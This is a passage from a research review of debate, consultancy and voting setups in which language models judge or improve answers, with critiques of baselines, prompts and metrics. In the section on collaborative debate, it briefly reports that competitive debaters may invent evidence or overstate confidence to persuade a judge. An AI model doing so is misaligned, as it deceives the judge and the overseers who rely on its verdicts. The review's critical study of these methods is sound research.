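A judge that accepts every answer can look good if most answers are correct. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers. Let $a$ be the number of correct answers the judge accepts, $r$ the number of wrong answers it rejects, and $e$ its total number of errors. Then

$$F_{\text{correct}} = \frac{2a}{2a+e}, \qquad F_{\text{incorrect}} = \frac{2r}{2r+e}$$

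and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

Suppose 74 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts all 100 has 74% accuracy, but its $F_{\text{incorrect}}$ is 0 and its macro-F1 is 0.43. Another judge that accepts 55 of the correct answers and rejects 19 of the 26 wrong ones also has 74% accuracy, but its macro-F1 is 0.70.

Consultancy can make a judge more willing to agree with the proposer, whether or not the proposer's answer is correct. If the proposer is usually right, accuracy may barely change or even rise, even though the judge has become worse at noticing mistakes.

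### When does a critic help a weaker judge?

Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, each of which requires a model to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. The proposer and the critic were copies of the same model. The table shows the gain in macro-F1, with 95% intervals for full debate.

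| Debater and judge | Task | Full debate over consultancy | Critic's opening over the answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +0.140 (0.105 to 0.178) | +0.185 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +0.140 (0.061 to 0.227) | +0.177 |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +0.157 (0.062 to 0.258) | +0.140 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +0.014 (−0.009 to 0.037) | −0.016 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.002 (−0.034 to 0.031) | +0.023 |

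Debate clearly helped in three pairs and had no detectable effect in the other two, although the experiment could have missed a gain of 0.03 to 0.05 in those two. The later speeches added little. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict after the critic's opening as after the full debate on 94% to 99% of questions.

The critic usually helped by exposing wrong answers. Its opening reduced the 35B Qwen judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 35.0 percentage points and raised its acceptance of correct ones by only 1.8. Opus 4.5, by contrast, rejected too many correct answers when judging alone, and the critic's opening raised its acceptance of them by 33.3 points.

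Elasky and colleagues propose two requirements for a gain. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of only summarizing them. In the samples of correct verdicts they reviewed, gpt-oss-20B checked the answer itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. In the three successful pairs, the rate was at least 78% in every condition.

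This rule is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it. The same two pairs failed both conditions, so the experiment cannot separate the conditions' effects. Judges in the successful pairs also ended within 0.03 of the critic's macro-F1, so an experimenter could have used the critic's verdict directly with almost no loss in score. The judge would matter more if the critic were trying to mislead it, but these critics were free to agree with a correct answer.

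In a preliminary test on code, more computation alone did not produce the gain. When two consultants each wrote and defended an answer, the 35B Qwen judge's macro-F1 rose by a non-significant 0.021, and Qwen3-4B's fell by 0.056. However, this control gives the judge another answer to assess rather than more attempts at the original one. A vote among several judge calls on the same answer would match the extra checking more closely.

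Errors in the answer key can also affect one condition more than another. In earlier experiments on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, judges accepted 90% of the answers marked wrong when they had heard a debate, compared with 30% when they had seen only the answer. The paper traces this to faulty specifications and tests. One task asked for a series of dates with both endpoints included, so January 1 to 10 should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge agreed, which the benchmark counted as an error. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

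### Two judges and two judge prompts

The largest code gain depended heavily on the judge's prompt. Elasky and colleagues kept the Qwen3.5-122B transcripts and reran only the judge's verdicts, using judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters. The original judge prompt contained four blocks of instructions:

- Work through an example before giving a verdict.
- Treat the proposer's defence as biased.
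- Find a specific input on which the program fails before marking it wrong.
- Lean towards "correct" when in doubt.

The simpler prompt removed all four. Elasky and colleagues had found cases where the judge invented a faulty counterexample and rejected an answer that both debaters considered correct. They expected the simpler prompt to help debate, but most of the improvement came in the conditions without a critic.

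| Condition | 35B, original prompt | 35B, simpler prompt | 122B, original prompt | 122B, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening-only consultancy | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.788 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Opening-only debate | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.839 |
| Debate's lead over consultancy | 0.140 | 0.073 | 0.033 | 0.019 |

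With the 35B judge, simplifying the prompt reduced debate's lead over consultancy by 0.067, almost half. With the 122B judge, it reduced the lead by 0.014. In both cases the lead shrank because consultancy improved, by 0.082 with the 35B judge and 0.015 with the 122B judge, and not because debate got worse.

Switching to the larger judge had an even larger effect, reducing the lead by 0.107 with the original prompt and 0.054 with the simpler one. With the larger judge and the simpler prompt, the lead was 0.019 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.044). An experimenter who tested only the smaller judge with the original prompt would have reported a lead seven times as large.

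The critic still helped the judge compared with seeing the answer alone. With the larger judge and simpler prompt, the critic's opening statement added 0.057 (0.028 to 0.086). Consultancy, where the proposer defends the answer without a critic, added 0.032, more than half of that gain.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that a sceptical prompt may handicap consultancy because a small judge, told to distrust the defence, tries to check the answer itself, makes a mistake and overrules a correct answer. If a critic has also examined the answer, the judge depends less on its own unreliable check.

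The other measurements fit this explanation only partly. With the original prompt, the 35B judge's main error was accepting wrong answers, as the 35-point drop after the critic's opening shows. Two of the four blocks in the prompt could have encouraged that error, because a judge that had to find a failing input, and to lean towards "correct" when it could not, would accept many faulty programs. A critic could supply the missing input. Removing the blocks one at a time would show whether the harm came from distrust, the standard of proof or the advice about doubtful cases.

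The critic's prompt was also less demanding than the judge's. In debate, but not in consultancy, the judge could therefore benefit from a verdict produced without the four blocks. Elasky and colleagues think this mismatch probably explains much of the prompt's effect, and they treat the 0.073 lead as the best estimate for the 35B judge.

With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, the simpler prompt lowered macro-F1 in all four conditions, by 0.024 to 0.069. Part of the drop came from formatting, because the share of readable verdicts after a full debate fell from over 99% to 87%. As with single-call prompts, an experimenter has to search for a good prompt separately for each model. Elasky and colleagues did not rerun the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so the gains of 0.140 and 0.157 in those experiments could also depend on the original wording.

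### Human judges, and models with an assigned belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges chose between a true and a false statement about science or technology. One pair concerned whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research into them. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in debates and one assigned side in consultancy. The debaters had no text hidden from the judge. Each judge answered before and after the arguments, so the first answer served as the judge-alone baseline.

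| Human judges | People | Correct before | Correct after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Debate improved accuracy significantly, while consultancy did not. The two methods corrected almost the same share of people, but consultancy misled far more, partly because the consultant argued for both the true and the false statements in separate sessions. A consultant free to choose its answer might have misled fewer people.

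The human groups also started ten points apart, which left the debate group more room to improve. On final scores alone, debate led by 8.9 points, with an approximate 95% interval of −6 to +24. The procedures also differed, since participants could question the consultant but only read a finished debate.

Carro and colleagues gave model judges a system prompt containing a general belief, which was true for half the judges (for example, that supersonic aircraft exist) and false for the other half. Because the models already knew most of the answers, this was meant to make as many judges start out mistaken as correct. The results below are for Claude Sonnet 4.

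| System prompt | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after | Debate, before | Debate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assigned belief | 84.4 | 76.6 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| True belief | 92.0 | 75.0 | 91.4 | 93.4 |
| False belief | 11.0 | 21.0 | 13.1 | 8.1 |

When judges had no assigned belief, accuracy fell under both debate and consultancy. When they had one, debate moved them slightly further towards it, while consultancy moved many of them away from it. Averaged over equal numbers of true and false beliefs, the final scores were nearly the same, at 50.8% for debate and 48.0% for consultancy.

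That average depends on the share of judges chosen to receive the true belief. If 80% of the judges had received it, debate would have led consultancy by about 76% to 64%. If only 20% had, consultancy would have led by about 32% to 25%. The system prompt therefore affects which procedure appears better, even though both arms receive it.

It also changes which models seem to benefit from debate. The table shows the change in accuracy from before the debate to after it, in percentage points.

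| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned beliefs, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −6.3 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o | −1.5 | +7.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.5 | +9.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +3.0 | +1.3 |

Of these models, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly without an assigned belief, and only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did with one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's final accuracy was 60.1% when the prompt assigned it a belief and 91.3% when it didn't. Its gain of nearly ten points recovered only part of the accuracy it had lost because of the prompt.

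Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt gave the judge competing instructions. The judge had to answer from its assigned perspective but change its view if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than misunderstanding the debate. They also tested consultancy only with Claude Sonnet 4, so the results for the other models cannot show whether debate works better than a single adviser.

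The paper's title contrasts human and model judges by how much they improved. The human judges improved by 16 points but finished at 57.6%, while these five models finished between 78.9% and 96.0% without an assigned belief. The models had less room to improve because they started with high scores, but that does not explain why some scores fell. Among smaller open models, Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after reading the debates.

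### A collaborative debate and its plain baseline

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) defend debate in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* by arguing that many experiments give the debaters the wrong goal. Debaters may invent evidence or overstate their confidence when they compete to persuade a judge, and may drop a useful objection when their goal is agreement. Chen and colleagues instruct each debater to add what the other missed and accept the other's valid points, while a judge makes the final decision.

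Their mathematical argument for this ranking evaluates competitive debate by the equilibrium that is worst for the judge, but collaborative debate by the one that is best. An equilibrium is a state in which neither debater gains by changing its strategy alone. Competitive debate has an equilibrium in which the messages contain no information about the correct answer. The proof therefore shows that competition does not guarantee useful arguments, but it does not show that collaboration does, so the case for the new procedure depends on the experiments.

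Chen and colleagues asked models to find errors in GPT-4's responses to three kinds of task, with 140 responses for each. Two different models first gave their own verdicts. In the collaborative version, a debate followed only if they disagreed, while in the competitive version the models debated every response. The first model in each pair was also the judge. They scored the verdicts with F2, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged responses that contain an error, with recall $R$, the share of faulty responses that the system flags:

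$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

F2 gives more weight to recall. The scores below, on a scale of 0 to 100, are averages over ten runs.

| First model and second model | Better single model | Collaborative | Consensus-seeking | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 83.1 | 82.4 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.9 | 42.9 |
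| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 79.8 | 77.2 | 60.8 |

Collaborative debate beat the better single model by 2.1 to 2.6 points in three of the four arrangements. It also beat 14 samples from either GPT-4o mini or Llama, which used a similar number of tokens, and a vote between the two models with up to 28 calls. The extra tokens therefore probably don't explain its lead over these baselines. Competitive debate improved when Chen and colleagues skipped the responses on which the models already agreed, but it still scored below collaborative debate for every pair.

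However, the single models and the debaters received different prompts. The single models were asked only to examine the response, explain their reasoning and give a verdict. The debaters were also told to choose two to four decisive checks, run them on both positions, quote the relevant requirements, name a possible flaw in their own argument and state their confidence. A program checked whether their quotations were exact. A single model could follow almost all of these instructions, and the same program could check its quotations, but the study had no such arm.

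Chen and colleagues tested some of this guidance by removing the quotation system, the confidence statement and the debaters' search for a flaw in their own argument. The average score in one arrangement fell only from 86.2 to 85.6, so these three parts mattered little within that debate. They might matter more to a model working alone, and the test did not remove the instruction to run decisive checks.

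Two GPT-4o mini debaters given the collaborative instructions scored about 80.9, slightly below the 82.2 of a single call. This makes it less likely that the prompt explains the whole gain. The improvement seems to depend on using two different models, which fits the paper's claim that they notice different errors.

The choice of F2 creates a more basic problem, because a program that flagged every response without reading it would score higher than every single model and every debate in these tests. Between 62% and 63% of the responses in each task contained an error, so the program would have perfect recall and an average F2 of about 89. Its macro-F1 would be only about 38 on the same scale. Collaborative debate may have made the judge better at recognizing errors, or only more willing to report them. Rescoring the existing verdicts with macro-F1 would help to distinguish the two.

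## In which settings has debate beaten matched baselines?

Answer debate has beaten a vote with at least as many model calls in a few experiments, usually by one to three points. In others, it has beaten a single model or a model that revises its own answer. None of the main comparisons below includes both an equal-call vote and revision without peers, so something other than the exchange of arguments could explain each lead.

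### Product listings and a ten-call vote

Huang and Caragea (2025), in *MADIAVE*, asked models for product details that a shop listing leaves unstated, such as the shape of a pendant. Each model saw the product's title and photograph and chose from a list of options. In the main test, two copies of GPT-4o answered 1,610 such questions, read each other's answers and explanations, and answered again. The debate scored 87.91%, compared with 86.69% for a majority vote over ten separate calls and 85.68% for one call.

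The debate and voting prompts in this study are unusually similar. The debate prompt repeats the question, category, title and options from the first round, then adds the agents' previous answers and an instruction to use the other agent's reasoning as advice and reconsider. The natural reading of "independent runs" is that the voting calls used the first-round prompt. If they did, the request to reconsider was the only instruction they lacked, and the debaters had no extra method or task rule.

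The debate's score is less secure. Huang and Caragea label it a five-round debate, but in every product category it equals the best score from any round. The clothing score comes from round five, the home goods score from round three, and the other three from round two. Nobody could choose these rounds without the answer key. The scores with one fixed design for all categories are lower:

| Procedure | Calls | Accuracy |
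|---|---|---|
| Debate, two agents, two rounds | 4 | 87.42 |
| Debate, two agents, five rounds | 10 | 86.83 |
| Debate, five agents, two rounds | 10 | 86.15 |
| Majority vote | 10 | 86.69 |

With ten calls each, one debate scores slightly higher than the vote and the other slightly lower. The category scores for the five-round debate actually average 87.21, so its lead may be half a point. The four-call debate is stronger evidence for debate because it beat the vote with fewer than half the calls. It averaged 87.52% over three repeated runs, so its score was not due to luck.

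Its lead over the vote is still only 0.73 points, or about 12 questions. At the usual 5% level, that lead is significant only if one procedure is right and the other wrong on fewer than about 2% of questions. For the reported lead of 1.22 points, the limit is about 6%. Huang and Caragea report no significance test for either comparison.

Debate helped most where GPT-4o started with low scores. On questions about size, its score rose from 26.55% to 54% after four rounds. A vote would be unlikely to produce this gain, because most of the samples would be wrong. One published exchange between two smaller models shows how an argument could help. One agent called a pendant round, and the other called it oval because it was taller than wide and the title gave a single measurement of 23.25 mm. The first agent then changed its answer to oval, which was correct. In another exchange, about a boot,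 the agents swapped answers, so the one that had been right became wrong.

A single GPT-4o agent might also have noticed the measurement on a second look. The study lacks the main control for this, an arm in which an agent reconsiders without reading a peer's response.

### When three samples give three answers

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, limited a single call, a three-sample vote and a debate to 960 generated tokens each per question. In the debate, two agents each gave an answer, a rebuttal and a closing statement, and a moderator then decided, for a total of seven calls.

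| Task and model | Single call | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Debate scored highest only for Llama on MuSiQue. Of the 300 questions there, debate was right and the vote wrong on 47, and the reverse was true on 37. This 3.3-point lead is not statistically significant (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.33; 95% interval −2.6 to +9.3 points).

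The models also wrote very different amounts under the equal ceiling. On MuSiQue, Llama's median output was 9 tokens for the single call, 26 for all three votes together and 518 for the debate. Nine tokens are enough for a name or a date but not for a chain of reasoning, so the debate was in effect the only procedure in which the model reasoned in writing. The procedures also had different system prompts. A single call with an instruction to reason step by step might have gained the same 3.4 points, and testing this would take very little compute.

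Debate beat the vote more clearly on questions where the three votes all differed. Llama's three samples gave three different answers on 74 questions. The vote scored 16% on these and debate scored 35%, because debate corrected 16 wrong answers and made two right answers wrong. A split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 800 tries. On the other 226 questions, debate did slightly worse than the vote. Ministral showed the same pattern more weakly, with 14 answers corrected and nine made wrong.

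When all three samples give different answers, a vote has to pick one arbitrarily, so it is a weak baseline on exactly the questions where debate did well. Debate used seven calls, and a vote over seven samples might have found a majority on many of those questions. Hu and colleagues also tested a rule that starts a debate only when all three samples differ. It beat the best fixed procedure by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but neither gain was statistically significant. The rule also misses most of the questions on which debate could help, because 31 of Llama's 47 corrections came where at least two samples had agreed on a wrong answer.

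### New candidates and better choices

A debate can raise the score in two ways. An agent can produce a correct answer that nobody gave at first, or the group can choose a correct answer that the first vote passed over. *When Debate Helps* separates the two. Let $V$ be the share of questions on which the first vote is correct, $H$ the share on which the vote is wrong but at least one agent is right, and $N$ the share on which no agent is right. The debate's gain over the first vote is

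$$G = H R + N I - V L$$

where $R$ is the share of passed-over answers that the debate recovers, $I$ the share of missing answers that it newly finds, and $L$ the share of correct votes that it spoils.

In one test, four variants of Qwen3-4B, made by adding small random changes to the model's weights, debated 300 MMLU-Redux questions for five rounds. The first vote was right on 217 questions. At least one agent had the correct answer on another 35, and none did on the remaining 48. Debate corrected 16 of the 35 and two of the 48, but changed six of the 217 correct answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of 12 questions, or four percentage points. Nearly all of the benefit came from choosing better among answers the agents already had.

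A better choice of answer could come from the final step, in which the agents voted and a judge call broke ties, rather than from the discussion. To separate the two, the study applied the same vote and tie-break to the answers saved from every round. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks and four groups of agents, one of which was ordinary copies of the model.

| Revisions so far | Accuracy after the final step | At least one agent correct | All agents agree |
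|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.45 | 83.99 | 66.49 |
| 1 | 77.99 | 85.32 | 72.13 |
| 2 | 78.34 | 82.20 | 86.14 |
| 3 | 78.52 | 80.56 | 91.71 |
| 5 | 78.22 | 79.26 | 95.81 |

The tie-break added only 0.36 points to the first vote, while three revisions added another 2.07. The first revision produced some new correct answers, but from the second onwards the agents lost correct alternatives as they came to agree. For the ordinary copies alone, five revisions gained 1.85 points, with a 95% interval of 0.54 to 3.18. This is clear evidence that something after round zero helped, and it rules out the final step as the cause. But the gain could also have come from agents reconsidering their answers without seeing their peers' answers.

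Revising answers also takes more calls, which a separate comparison accounts for. After three revisions, or 16 calls, ordinary debate averaged 74.79% with Qwen3-4B, against 71.58% for a vote of 20 samples. With OLMo-3-7B, the scores were 60.12% and 58.24%. These averages cover eight question sets and give a set of 60 questions the same weight as one of 739. Most of debate's lead with Qwen comes from one small set on morality, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, the lead is 0.8 points. Five later runs of the same debate at the same temperature averaged 67.7% on that set, a difference far too large to be normal variation between runs. The vote was not repeated, so its 30% may be just as unrepresentative. With OLMo, debate answered only eight more of the 1,685 questions correctly than the vote did.

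The wording of the debate prompt made little difference overall. One prompt instructed agents to verify their answer and write a short note about the most important agreement or disagreement. The other instructed them to compare solutions and revise if needed. Starting from identical first answers, the two versions finished at 78.17% and 78.10%, although individual results differed by up to 2.5 points in either direction. The gain of about two points therefore does not depend on one particular wording. But both prompts instructed agents to reconsider their answers, so this comparison does not show how much a lone agent would gain from the same instruction.

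The study also tested whether agents respond to the quality of an argument. It kept the question and candidate answers fixed, and gave an agent either a correct explanation or an equally long wrong one, with the stated answers removed from both. Compared with a neutral message, the correct explanation moved the agent towards the right answer more than the wrong one moved it away. This held for both models on both benchmarks, with 50 questions in each case. In the voting model of Choi and colleagues, agents only count answers, so this difference would not arise. Part of the difference might come from the extra text, if reading any worked reasoning makes the correct answer more likely.

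### Debates between different models

Copies of one model tend to share mistakes, so a natural remedy is to have different models debate. Zhang, Cui and colleagues argued for this and for stricter evaluation in *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025). Strict evaluation matters even more for debates between different models, because they have several possible baselines and it is easy to pick a weak one.

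Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on questions with two options, and their errors are independent. A debate among them scores 78.

| Baseline, all with the debaters' prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average member | 70.0 |
| Best member, one call | 80.0 |
| Vote across the three models | 78.8 |
| Vote of three calls to the best member | 89.6 |

These numbers are invented, and real samples from one model would be less independent than the last row assumes. The debate beats the average member by eight points but falls short of the best member, which someone with access to all three models could call alone. It also falls slightly short of the vote across the models, which already benefits from their different errors. A mixed debate needs to beat both the best member and the vote before anyone can credit the discussion. Every baseline call needs to use the debaters' prompt, because a weak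 prompt could make the best member look worse than it is. As with roles, the experimenter should choose the best member on separate questions.

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger tests of mixed debate. Its benchmark has about 2,600 short stories, and the model must decide whether a character's behaviour follows the etiquette of a given country, violates it or does neither. Seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters debated in all 21 possible pairs. Each model answered, wrote feedback on the other's answer and then gave a final decision. When the two still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, read the debate and decided.

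| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One small model, without the etiquette rule | 48.6 |
| One small model, with the rule in the prompt | 66.9 |
| The same, after reflecting on its own answer | 68.9 |
| The same, after debate | 71.7 |
| Debate, with the judge settling disagreements | 76.3 |
| Judge model alone | 79.2 |

The averages for the small models are calculated from the published scores. The largest gain in the table came from adding one sentence to the prompt that stated the relevant custom. This added 18 points, about twice what the debate added afterwards. Ki and colleagues gave this sentence to the single models as well as the debaters, so it does not inflate the debate's lead.

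With that prompt, the final decision beat both members of the pair in 20 of 21 pairings. Debate also improved the individual agents by nearly three points more than self-reflection did, with the same three steps per agent, which is good evidence that a partner can help more than self-reflection alone. However, some of that benefit comes from weak agents copying a stronger model's answer.

The judge, Gemma 2 27B, is a simpler baseline for the final score. Alone, it answered 79.2% of the questions correctly, 2.9 points more than the average debate it judged. Only two of the 21 pairs did better, both with 79.7%. Ki and colleagues present the result as small models reaching the accuracy of a much larger one, but anyone running this system already has the larger model. Six calls to the small models probably also take more computation than one call to the judge.

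The study's main comparison doesn't include a baseline in which the two models answer independently, without discussion, and the judge settles their disagreements. Since the judge is more accurate than either debater, that baseline might score as well as the debate.

The debaters also started out less accurate than the single-call baseline. Judging by the single-model scores, both members of an average pair would be right on about 52% of the stories, but in the debates both agents' first answers were right on only 29.5%. The rise to 63.7% after discussion therefore overstates how much debate improved on ordinary single calls.

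A stronger model can also lose accuracy when it debates a weaker one. When Llama 3.2 11B debated GPT-4o in Huang and Caragea's experiment, Llama's score on heel height rose by 25.6 points, while GPT-4o's scores on three attributes fell by 0.8 to 3.3 points. The debate therefore looks like a great success only if the baseline is Llama alone. Two other mixed-model experiments are inconclusive, because the team in *The Cost of Consensus* gained on one benchmark and lost on another, and Chen and colleagues gave their debaters fuller instructions than the baselines.

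### Training a model to use its peers' answers

If ordinary models judge each other's arguments badly, training might improve them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train three small Qwen models on math problems. For each problem, the procedure works as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions, and a program checks the final answers.
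2. The program picks two solutions, either at random or one each from the two most common answers.
3. The model reads both and writes four or eight new solutions.
4. The program rewards correct answers from both stages.

When the program picks the two most common answers, it shuffles their order. Otherwise the model could learn to favour whichever came first, since the most common answer is more often correct.

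The reasoning behind the method extends the vote-counting model of Choi and colleagues. An agent now also adds weight from its own assessment of the arguments. Take the earlier example of an agent with weights of 7 and 3, which expects 3.5 of the five answers it reads to be correct. If its own assessment adds five more units and puts four of them on the correct answer, its expected belief becomes

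$$\frac{7 + 3.5 + 4}{10 + 5 + 5} = 0.725$$

instead of staying at 0.70. The belief rises because the assessment put 80% of its weight on the correct answer, more than the 70% the agent started with. An assessment that put 60% there would lower it. The theory also predicts smaller gains in later rounds, because each new piece of evidence counts for less as the total weight grows, and the agents' answers become more alike.

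Liu and colleagues report that this training improves both debate scores and the accuracy of the model working alone, which makes the gain in debate scores harder to interpret. If training raises the first vote from 60% to 65% and the debate from 61% to 67%, the debate score rises six points, but its lead over the vote grows only from one point to two. The other five points come from better first answers. To test whether a model has learned to debate, an experimenter has to compare debate's lead over the vote before and after training, using the same prompt both times. Liu and colleagues also compare a debate that takes ten calls with a vote of five first answers, so the experimenter would need to add a vote of ten to match the number of calls.

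Self-debate training also needs a matched baseline. It generates four or eight extra solutions per pair, and ordinary training with the same number of extra solutions might improve the model too.

### Different errors, different information or checkable answers?

The best-supported idea is that debate helps when agents make different errors. In *When Debate Helps*, groups of altered models, chosen because they solved different questions, beat ordinary debate by an average of 1.0 to 2.0 points over five runs. Across the 21 model pairs in the etiquette study, the share of stories that at least one model got right correlated with the final debate score at about 0.45.

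For Qwen3-4B, *When Debate Helps* reports a higher correlation, 0.77, between the share of passed-over correct answers and the debate's gain. That figure is probably too high, because both quantities are calculated by subtracting the first vote's score, and a score that is low by chance raises both.

A group whose members make different errors still has to recognize the right answer. On the math benchmark MATH500, every OLMo group in that study passed over correct answers worth 3.3 to 6.3 points and finished with lower accuracy than its first vote. A vote across different models also benefits from different errors, so a debate has to pick the right answer more often than that vote to justify the extra calls.

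Differences in information between agents explain little of the evidence on answer debate, because the agents in all these experiments received the same question and supporting material. Models trained on different data may still know different things, as assumed in the etiquette study, but none of these experiments tested how giving one agent a document that another lacked affects accuracy. This explanation has more support in judged debate, where debaters can quote a text that the judge cannot read.

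The results do not show debate doing best on math. We would expect them to if debate worked mainly by letting agents check each other's answers, since anyone can redo a calculation. Debate trailed the vote by more than 22 points for Llama on GSM8K, possibly because a limit of 192 tokens for the first answer left too little room for the working, and it lowered OLMo's score on MATH500. Yet it raised GPT-4o's accuracy on product sizes, where a measurement in the product's title can give the answer. Whether an agent can check an answer seems to depend on the model as much as on the question. OLMo may be unable to verify a calculation that Qwen can, and an agent that cannot verify an answer has little to go on except how many others agree.
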